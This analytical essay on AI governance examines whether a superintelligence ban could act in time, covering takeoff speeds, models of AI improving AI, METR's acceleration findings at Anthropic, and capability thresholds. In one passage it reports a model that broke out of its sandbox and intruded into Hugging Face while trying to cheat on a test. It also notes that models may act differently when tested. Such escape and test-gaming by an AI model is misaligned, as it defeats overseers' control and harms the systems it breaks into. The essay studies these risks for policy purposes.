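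Some people thought the proposal was insincere. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said that Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wanted to keep going at full speed and that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown. Fudan University noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing days earlier, at a valuation of nearly a trillion dollars.

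Whatever Anthropic's motives, its change of policy is good evidence against relying on one developer's promise while its rivals are free to continue. It is weaker evidence against a law, because a company can rewrite its own policy but can't repeal a statute, and a statute would also bind its domestic competitors. However, a legislature that had promised to halt its own industry at a named capability would be similarly tempted to break that promise if another country were about to take the lead.

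Events later in 2026 gave more support to the idea that people will act once they can see the danger. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported that they asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. On 12 September, Amodei wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," according to The Straits Times. He said he had changed his mind over the previous few months as he grew more worried about AI's ability to improve itself, and he also pointed to the attack on Hugging Face.

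This was a large shift, because slowing development goes further than blocking a product. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that in June Amodei thought the government should be able to block dangerous deployments. He still wasn't asking anyone to halt, and said progress would "still seem fast". He hoped to gain an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, and to use it to make them safer.

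Other AI leaders quickly voiced support. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed to one of Amodei's proposals, to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Elon Musk, whom Giansiracusa had named as someone who would never slow down, wrote that "Dario is right", ABC News reported. But outside evaluators don't slow anything down by themselves, and the parts of the plan that might do so depend on governments. American officials would have to let competitors coordinate without breaking antitrust law, and democratic governments would have to persuade authoritarian ones not to speed up.

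Amodei also warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm that could take over the whole internet. If he was right, he saw the danger less than a year ahead. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* had already criticised him for wanting transparency laws first and binding rules later. It pointed out that California passed SB 53, a fairly mild transparency law, in September 2025, almost three years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. A binding law that took as long would arrive about two years after AI might have become able to lead such a swarm.

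The employees' statement suggests a better version of the late pause, in which governments put the means for a pause in place early and postpone only the decision to use them. This would avoid most of the delay in passing a law, but it would still depend on officials accepting evidence that some experts dispute, at a time when stopping would be very expensive.

### If AI is a normal technology

All these proposals assume a dangerous final stretch. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the world as electricity did, gradually over decades.

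Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that a new capability changes little until people build useful products with it and reorganise their work around them. Electricity took nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station to make a clear difference to productivity, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. They expect hospitals and other institutions where mistakes can kill to be especially slow to adopt AI. They also distinguish capability from power, meaning the ability to change the world. A highly capable model has little power until people connect it to something important and let it act, and people can refuse to do that or supervise it closely.

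If this is right, a government doesn't need to identify the moment when AI becomes superintelligent. It has years to watch how people use each new system and to correct mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want policy to focus on resilience, strengthening society's defences so that it can absorb accidents and misuse. A good filter for fraudulent emails, for instance, works whichever model wrote them. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting powerful AI to a few approved developers, partly because a failure at one of them could then do great damage.

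Kaplan takes a similar view in Persuasion and would regulate what people do with AI. He also doubts that self-improvement can run away, because every process has some limit. A programmer might cut the time a browser takes to fetch a page from ten seconds to one, and then to a tenth of a second, but the browser can never fetch the page before somebody asks for it. Even so, AI could improve far beyond human ability before reaching such a limit.

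Kaplan and Amodei draw opposite lessons from the attack on Hugging Face. Kaplan points out that OpenAI had disabled the model's safeguards and told it to attempt advanced hacking. After breaking out, the model finished its task and reported the results. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and both companies fixed the flaws. Kaplan sees this as a tool carrying out a badly chosen instruction, and considers the outcome fairly encouraging for anyone who believes in resilience.

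The incident counts more against the idea that capability turns into power only through slow adoption. Nobody at Hugging Face had adopted the model or let it in. It got in because it was good at hacking and had found a way onto the internet. A model can be dangerous in this way without goals of its own if it follows a human instruction very persistently. The damage was limited, but the model was only trying to cheat on a test, and one with a more harmful aim might have done more.

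AI companies are another exception to slow adoption, and probably the most important one for superintelligence. A hospital has to satisfy regulators and retrain its staff, but an AI developer can use a new model in its own research the same day. The Irish Times reported that by May 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably answer that writing code is only part of research, and that experiments still take chips and time. The figure also doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. But slow adoption in the rest of the economy wouldn't lengthen the window if the steps to superintelligence took place inside a few companies.

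Someone who thinks AI is probably a normal technology, but isn't sure, might support a ban triggered only at superintelligence. If superintelligence never arrives, the ban would do very little harm, whereas a cap on training compute would hold back useful models every year. Kaplan would disagree that the harm would be small, since he thinks nobody could enforce the ban without stopping ordinary research too. If superintelligence becomes possible sooner than expected, the ban will help only if it deters the people who could build it.

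## How long the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence might be

A government that waited until human-level AI existed might have anywhere from days to decades to act before superintelligence arrived. People were arguing about how long the gap would be well before language models existed, and measurements of those models still leave a lot of room for disagreement.

### Slow, moderate and fast takeoff

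In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good made the original case for a short gap. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than every human at such tasks could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that this conclusion doesn't follow if each improvement is harder to find than the last.

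In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence a takeoff. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. In a slow takeoff, governments would have time to pass laws, see how they worked and amend them. A moderate takeoff would leave some time to react, but probably not enough to build new institutions. In a fast takeoff, people could rely only on preparations they had already made.

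The best-known dispute about takeoff is between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback. Yudkowsky expected a sudden jump. A human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same layout, yet humans have been to the Moon. He argued that a modest change in an AI's design might make a similarly large difference to its abilities, perhaps with little warning.

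Christiano replied in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff speeds", that evolution didn't select apes for skill with technology. AI companies are trying very hard to make AI useful, so they should find and sell a mediocre version of any valuable ability before they find an excellent one. Christiano proposed an economic test of who was right. In what Christiano called a slow takeoff, world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. If Yudkowsky was right, there might be no such four-year period.

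Christiano's slow takeoff is still very fast. World output now takes more than 20 years to double. Suppose the next doubling takes four years, and each one after that takes half as long as the one before. Growth is smooth, but once the one-year doubling ends, all the remaining doublings fit into the following year. A legislature that waited for the one-year doubling to finish as proof would have at most 12 months left to act.

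Gradual progress therefore gives people warning, but the warning may come too late for them to use it. That depends on how fast AI is progressing when it starts doing the research, and whether progress then speeds up.

### A simple model of AI that improves AI

Let S be the quality of AI software, measured by how much a developer can get out of a fixed stock of chips. If engineers find a way to train the same model with half the compute, S doubles. Let R be all the research that anyone has done on AI software so far, and suppose that

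S = R^r.

The exponent r is the number of times software quality doubles when total research doubles. It is lower when good ideas are running out, because the same increase in research then improves software less.

Now suppose AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research per day, so R grows at a rate proportional to S. With suitable units, dR/dt = S. Then

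dS/dt = r × R^(r−1) × dR/dt = r × S^(2−1/r),

where the last step uses R = S^(1/r). Dividing by S gives a proportional growth rate of r × S^(1−1/r). This rises as the software improves if r is above 1, stays constant if r is exactly 1, and falls if r is below 1. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r−1) times as long as the one before.

Suppose the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Sixth doubling takes | All six doublings take | Time left after three doublings |
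|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.9 months | 22 months | 7 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 36 months | 18 months |
| 0.7 | 26 months | 86 months | 61 months |

At r = 1.5, each doubling is so much shorter than the last that infinitely many would fit into about 29 months. Real software would reach some limit first, but the arithmetic matches the intelligence explosion Good described. At r = 0.7, progress slows down even though AI does all the research.

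The last column matters most for a trigger that officials notice halfway. A government with a law already in force and the five-month response lag from the earlier worked example would act just in time at r = 1.5. A government that still had to pass a law, with a lag of 24 months, would act too late at r = 1.5 and also at r = 1, where progress isn't accelerating.

The starting pace can matter as much as r. If human-level AI let a company run a huge number of artificial researchers at once, the first doubling might take one month instead of six. All the times in the table would then be one-sixth as long, and even at r = 0.7 all six doublings would take about 14 months. So showing that r is below 1 rules out an explosion, but doesn't show that governments would have enough time.

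Nobody knows how many doublings of software efficiency separate human-level AI from superintelligence. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On figures that Cunningham and colleagues use, six doublings would add about 27 points to it. That is about two-thirds more than the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. It seems doubtful that a gain of that size would turn an AI that matches a skilled human into one that far outperforms everyone at nearly everything, but the index was not designed to measure that.

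### What is known about the returns to research

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Eth and Davidson concluded from past software improvements that r could plausibly be above 1. In a follow-up the same year, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden used a range for r of 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of about 1.2. That range covers every row of the table and extends well beyond it.

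Davidson and Houlden's follow-up also includes factors that the simple model leaves out, especially how much progress jumps when AI first takes over the research and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They think there is about a 60% chance that AI will squeeze more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it will squeeze in more than ten. In the 60% case, governments would lose most of the three years that the earlier worked example gave them at the 2025 pace.

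These probabilities apply only after AI has fully automated AI research. They also rest on judgement, since nobody has observed a fully automated AI laboratory. The wide range for r matters more than the exact percentages, because it shows how little the historical record can rule out.

### When acceleration sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists and AI researchers, ask a slightly different question. They want to know when AI progress would keep speeding up without any more people or chips. Better software makes AI more capable, more capable AI adds to the research effort, and more research effort improves the software. Each link has a strength, which economists call an elasticity: the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

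(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to software) > 1.

The return to research is r in the simple model. That model assumes that doubling software quality doubles research effort, so the other two terms multiply to 1 and the condition reduces to r > 1.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate r at 1 because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They use 6.5 for the response of capability to software, based on the relationship between training compute and scores on Epoch's index. The condition then holds if one extra point on the index raises research effort by at least 15%, since 1/6.5 is about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research at least 15% more productive.

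The actual gain seems to be smaller. Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a fourfold gain comes to 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think this is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because researchers' labour is only one input to research. They conclude that AI progress wasn't yet sustaining its own acceleration, but the feedback loop was getting stronger.

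Kwa (2026), of the nonprofit evaluator METR, approached the same problem by looking at how much code was merged. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculates that if each line is as useful as before, coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. An exact doubling would come to only about 4% a point.

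The conclusion depends heavily on the estimate of r, though. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate in which software efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research effort still triples, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to roughly 7%, which the 9% figure exceeds. An estimate of 2.5-fold yearly growth gives an r of about 0.8 and a threshold of 18%. In the simple model, the six doublings would take about a year and a half under the tenfold estimate and more than four years under the 2.5-fold estimate. Outsiders can't narrow this range much further without data that the companies keep private, such as how much they spend on running AI researchers.

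### What could slow it down

A shortage of chips could slow research even if AI greatly increased the supply of ideas. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute on experiments and other work outside its final training runs. If AI produced ten times as many ideas but the company had no more chips, most of the ideas would have to wait to be tested. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have also reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so the same chips could keep testing ideas faster. AI may also get better at choosing which experiments to run. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

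The need for human experts could also slow progress. If AI did all of the research except the parts that require good judgment, the pace would depend on how quickly a few experts could supply that judgment. Data could run short too, especially for skills that are hard to practise on a computer.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI progress to come in "growth spurts", because AI is better at improving some parts of training than others. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The total cost falls from 2 units to 1.01, so training becomes slightly less than twice as efficient, and further work on the cheaper process achieves almost nothing. The spurt would then end unless AI also learned to improve the other process.

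AI only has to be good at improving algorithms for the loop to work, so the loop might speed up progress in just the skills that are easy to check. That would lengthen the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence as the Statement defines it.

Other feedback could instead speed up progress. More capable AI earns more money, which buys more chips and data. This is slower than improving software because it requires building factories and data centres, which the public may oppose. Local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

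These bottlenecks make a gap of hours or days hard to believe, because a company would have to improve its models enormously with hardly any time to run experiments. But they don't make a gap of decades look likely. Months or a few years seems the most reasonable guess, and in that time a government with a law already in force might or might not act soon enough.

### METR's measurement at Anthropic

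The best evidence on whether the loop has started is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

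METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The main evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval covers only part of the uncertainty. When METR analysed the scores in other reasonable ways, it got figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or that Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than other companies do. Overall, METR wouldn't be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

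A faster pace could have many causes. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't one of them, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. A single invention, for example, can speed up progress without starting a feedback loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

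In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong commenter redrew METR's graph with a single large jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate. This also fits the data quite well, and would mean a smaller acceleration than METR's headline figure, though still a substantial one.

The acceleration is easier to see from inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that capabilities jumped with Mythos but the pace of progress did not lastingly change. That is hard to argue once the unreleased models are included. A government that relied on released models would have noticed the acceleration late.

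Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. This included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can therefore check the trend in AECI scores, but they have to trust METR that AI is its main cause, which is the claim that matters most for the window. Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

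METR's assessment found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers saw "signs of life". But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from increasing over the next year. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

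This looks more like Christiano's picture than Yudkowsky's, because AI began to speed up AI research while humans still did essential parts of it, and people could measure the effect. So by the time AI can do all the research, progress may already be much faster than it was in 2025.

### Cotra's extrapolation

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra argues that if the overall pace of progress has doubled, AI must be making researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

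AI improves through better software and more training compute. Suppose each used to provide half the progress. If compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. To allow for some uncertainty, Cotra uses a factor of two to three.

Software progress in turn depends on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally and uses a standard economic formula in which multiplying labour by some factor multiplies progress by the square root of that factor. A two- to threefold speed-up in software would then need four to nine times as much labour. Keeping up that pace would take still more, because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra estimates that about ten times as much labour would be needed, which is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff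 informally report from their internal models.

Cotra compares a tenfold speedup in research to living in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside. This helps more than giving each researcher a team of ten, because ten people can't do ten days' work in one day if each step depends on the last.

If better AI speeds up researchers further, and they then build better AI sooner, the acceleration compounds. Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. That could happen if, for instance, superintelligence were three years away at the old pace of progress, but research started at twice that pace and doubled in speed after six months. The first six months would produce one year's worth of progress and the next six would produce two, so superintelligence would arrive after 12 months. If the pace stayed at twice the old one, it would take 18 months.

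The estimate of ten depends heavily on METR's headline figure. If we instead use the 1.4-fold figure for all developers and assume that half of earlier progress came from software, the same steps give a software speed-up of 1.8 and a labour gain of only about three. These results don't yet account for ideas getting harder to find.

The compounding is more doubtful than the estimate of ten. Even in Cotra's formula, going from ten times the labour to 100 times would speed up software progress only about threefold, and less if experiments are a tighter constraint than the formula assumes. Because researchers find the easy ideas first, AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold the pace at double. Cunningham and colleagues tried to determine whether it grows fast enough with their 15% threshold. A tenfold gain over the 16 points they used would come to just above 15% a point. But Anthropic's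 staff were describing newer models, which presumably score higher, so the gain per point would be smaller.

Cotra calls the extrapolation naive, and it is better read as a warning about how short the window could be than as a forecast. Still, forecasters have recently underestimated progress. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Extrapolating from Anthropic's data on how much research its models lead, Benjamin Todd expects Claude to lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and perhaps come close to full automation by the end of that year.

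### Google DeepMind's slower picture

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) reported no significant speed-up in Google DeepMind's own progress. This is a serious problem for the view that METR's result holds for AI in general. DeepMind has excellent researchers, vast numbers of chips and strong models. If AI could double the pace of research wherever people used it heavily, DeepMind should have seen some speed-up.

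DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression a few weeks later. He told the Financial Times on 29 November that recursive self-improvement was a significant factor in the company's recent gains and faster releases (Faridi, 2026, *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI now helps the company's researchers design models, generate training data and find bugs. Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between 13 October and 18 November.

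The two accounts may be compatible. AI could contribute a growing share of progress while the total rate stays the same, if the remaining problems are getting harder. Four releases in five weeks are also better evidence of how quickly Google can ship products than of how quickly its best model is improving. Kavukcuoglu didn't claim that the process runs without people. An executive's remark to a newspaper is weaker evidence than a formal safety report, but it is more recent, and things could have changed since October.

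Even if DeepMind's progress is steady, that gives governments little extra time, because a ban has to take effect before the fastest developer builds superintelligence. On present evidence, Anthropic's progress is speeding up more than DeepMind's, and Anthropic has not shared most of the evidence about how long that might continue.

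## Whether dangerous capabilities can be recognised before training is finished

The best time to discover that a model is dangerous is before its training ends, while one company still controls it. Developers can forecast one property of an unfinished model very accurately, but that property is a poor predictor of what the model will be able to do.

### What a developer knows before a run starts

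During pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss measures how badly it does on average. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models of different sizes and found that the loss L closely followed

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28,

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A developer chooses N and D in advance, so it can calculate the loss before the run starts. OpenAI used a similar formula, called a scaling law, to predict GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

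Such a forecast is of little use to a regulator, because nobody could tell from it whether a larger model could hack into a bank. For a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens of data, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Making both numbers ten times larger takes about a hundred times as much compute and reduces the loss to 1.81. The probability that the model typically assigns to the correct next token rises from about 14% to 16%.

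OpenAI also tried to predict particular abilities. It forecast GPT-4's success on most of a set of programming problems quite accurately, using models trained with at most a thousandth as much compute. But on a test of whether a model could judge a past decision without being swayed by its outcome, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 got almost everything right.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

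In 2022, Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if larger models had it and smaller ones didn't. In one of their examples, versions of GPT-3 got almost no simple arithmetic right until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, after which their scores rose sharply. If dangerous abilities appeared this way, testing smaller models would give no warning.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo at Stanford argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of the apparent sudden jumps in language models' abilities came from how the tests were scored. A test that requires an exact answer gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit. When the researchers gave partial credit, the same models' scores rose smoothly with size.

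Suppose a task has many steps, a model has the same chance of getting each step right, and one mistake ruins the result.

| Success at each step | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 50-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

Scoring each step would show a small, steady improvement as accuracy per step rose from 90% to 99%, but a tester who looked only at finished 50-step tasks would see almost no ability at 90% and a fairly dependable one at 99%.

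Schaeffer and colleagues were probably right about most of the examples, but that only partly helps a government. Someone who completes 49 of the 50 steps needed to break into a network hasn't got in, so the harm can still appear suddenly even if the underlying skill grows smoothly. Scoring each step gives warning only if the testers know what the steps are, which they might for a familiar kind of cyberattack but not for a method nobody has thought of. The table also leaves out real models' ability to notice and correct their mistakes.

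Developers haven't ruled out real jumps either. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one of its limitations that relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

### How well recent forecasts have done

Forecasters now usually extend a trend across many models instead of predicting one model's performance from its compute. In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues predicted that the best AI agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming problems, by the start of 2026. The best published score then was about 81%. The forecast was quite accurate, with an error of about six points, but a familiar test is easier to forecast than an ability nobody has measured.

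METR's time horizon is more useful for estimating how long governments have. A model's time horizon is how long a human would need to do the tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and was about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. At that rate, it would have reached 12 hours in about March 2027. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, 13 months earlier.

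METR had noticed that progress seemed to have sped up in 2024, with a doubling time closer to four months. Anyone who trusted this shorter trend would have expected a 12-hour horizon in about April 2026, only two months after it was actually reached. A good forecast was therefore available, but people had to choose it over one based on five more years of data. A government that needed five months to respond would have had no time left if it had chosen the wrong one.

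The next model, Claude Mythos Preview, was harder to place on the earlier trend. In its April 2026 *System Card*, Anthropic described "a striking leap" in the model's test scores. A forum post, *Over eight months of progress in two*, converted the rise in Anthropic's capability index into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon, from 12 hours to 87. At one doubling every seven months, that rise would have taken 20 months.

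METR couldn't check the estimate properly because only five of the 228 tasks in its collection would take a human 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. If a model solved three of those five, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. METR therefore stopped giving precise figures above 16 hours. Longer tasks would help, but somebody has to design them and measure how long skilled people take, and timing even one person on a month-long task is expensive.

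By November, METR's staff thought the problem was getting worse. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure". Mowshowitz points out that METR's team hadn't expected the acceleration it found at Anthropic.

### Testing a model during and after training

A developer can test saved copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, so it doesn't have to rely on forecasts alone. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 required tests each time effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) grew fourfold. The company aimed to set its warning levels so that a model would trigger them with about a sixth of the effective compute it would need to become dangerous.

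A 90-day training run that uses compute at a steady rate will have used a sixth of it by day 15. A warning on that day would leave 75 days to stop the run if the model only became dangerous at the end. That would be enough time for a developer willing to stop, or for an official who already had the power to order it, but not for a legislature that still had to pass a law.

However, improvements to a finished model can easily use up the sixfold margin. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson and colleagues surveyed such improvements, including better prompts, access to tools and a little further training. They found that most improved performance on the relevant test by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, usually for less than 1% of the original training cost. A model comfortably below the danger level could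 end up just under it after one such improvement and well past it after two.

Sometimes a model performs better just because a request is worded differently. In 2022, researchers at Google gave their PaLM model examples that showed the working before each answer. Its score on school mathematics problems rose from 18% to 57%, with no change to its weights. A test run before that discovery would have greatly underestimated what users could later get the model to do.

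Dangerous capabilities are harder to recognise in checkpoints, because they haven't yet had all of their post-training. Anthropic now reviews models before its staff use them widely, but the evidence comes mostly or entirely from older checkpoints, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested.

ARC-AGI-3 shows how much a model's score can depend on the testing conditions. The test puts a model in unfamiliar, game-like environments whose rules it must work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quoted in a review of the model.

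Suppose a legislature had decided in March that a score of 50% on ARC-AGI-3 would trigger restrictions. That score would have looked very distant, but a model passed it within eight months. The test would then have been of little use for a second, higher trigger, because one model already had a perfect score. A law could let an agency replace old tests with harder ones, but the agency would have to find new tests faster than developers' models reached top scores on them.

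Some abilities can't have a threshold of this kind. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the American government first and are withholding the methods and the names of the algorithms. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Neither the agency nor the companies saw an immediate threat to the public.

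Nobody could have written a test with these weaknesses as the correct answers, because nobody knew they existed. A test made from older, solved problems might have suggested that the models were good at cryptography, but it couldn't have shown that they would find new weaknesses in algorithms people still rely on.

The discovery is also evidence for testing. The companies learned about it before releasing the models, in time to warn governments and bring forward their own switch to newer encryption standards. A rule against release could have worked here, but a rule meant to stop anyone from creating such a model would have been too late because both companies already had one.

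### Anthropic's early-warning threshold

For a superintelligence ban, the ability to do AI research is the most important capability to detect early, because it could shorten the time left to detect other dangerous capabilities. Anthropic has tried to create a warning for it.

Anthropic's first attempts to recognise dangerous capabilities relied heavily on asking its staff. In February 2026, it concluded that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR reviewed the evidence and agreed, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since. It thought the staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that AI might greatly speed up research before it could do all of it, and asked for indicators that would give earlier notice.

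The policy Anthropic put into effect in July has a threshold that AI can meet before it does all the research. According to Cotra, the threshold requires that Anthropic observe or expect progress in AI capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. This faster progress must also be plausibly due to AI automating the research, rather than to more compute or other inputs.

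Anthropic regards a doubling of the normal pace as "a potential early warning" of something much worse. Mowshowitz reports that the danger is a loop of automated research that produces the equivalent of a thousandfold to ten-billionfold scale-up within a year. The warning is therefore meant to leave time for a response.

Anthropic's August risk report covered models up to 15 July. In the public version, the company acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below a factor of two, and it thought the true figure was probably lower, but it still considered it "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

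Using figures from that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator pointed to a speed-up of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". On 5 November, METR published its conclusion that the July models had posed a low catastrophic risk but had plausibly crossed the threshold.

That same week in November, Anthropic told prospective investors in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. According to METR, the company had plausibly met it in July. Cotra concluded from METR's findings and Anthropic's own policy that the company had already met it.

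An estimate of 1.97 is only 1.5% below the threshold of two, and METR's range of plausible figures for October ran from well below two to well above it. A measurement that rough cannot show which side of two the company is on. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, made a similar point when he wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but "it's hard to say exactly how much".

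A legislature could address this by deciding in advance which side to favour when the evidence is uncertain. Anthropic's second condition already requires only a plausible link to AI. If the law applied the same standard to the doubling, the private August report would have been enough to meet it. This standard would also produce more false alarms, which might be acceptable if an alarm led to an inspection but would be harder to defend if it shut down a company.

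The delay also matters, because METR published its finding 113 days after the date it applied to. That is slightly longer than the whole 3.6-month window in the earlier example where progress runs at ten times the 2025 pace. METR spent most of that time working inside the company, with more access than it had expected, though it didn't try the unreleased models itself. An inspector might take longer if they first had to demand the records, or be much quicker if they received them continuously. Anthropic could also have published its own doubts in August.

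Even an undisputed alarm would not have stopped development. Anthropic's policy lists measures it plans to complete by the time it reaches the threshold, including far stronger security and comprehensive logs of its AI development. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic is not close to finishing all of them and that they would be insufficient anyway. He also expects AI companies to change a threshold if a model crosses it but seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as if it had crossed the threshold. That flexibility may lead to sensible decisions, but it means outsiders can't rely on the written threshold to predict what a company will do.

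Whether a model counts as dangerous can depend as much on the measure used as on the threshold. Anthropic's August report covered Model 2, which the company was using internally and did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). On Anthropic's general capability index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of its predecessor, or about a month's progress. But on CoBench, which tests whether models can find the causes of problems that Anthropic's researchers had already solved, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview.

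Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% on CoBench would indicate a model that could fully replace its research staff. A regulator who watched only the general index might have thought that little had changed. CoBench has its own bias, because Anthropic removed the problems that Mythos Preview could solve reliably, which lowered that model's score and made later models look better by comparison.

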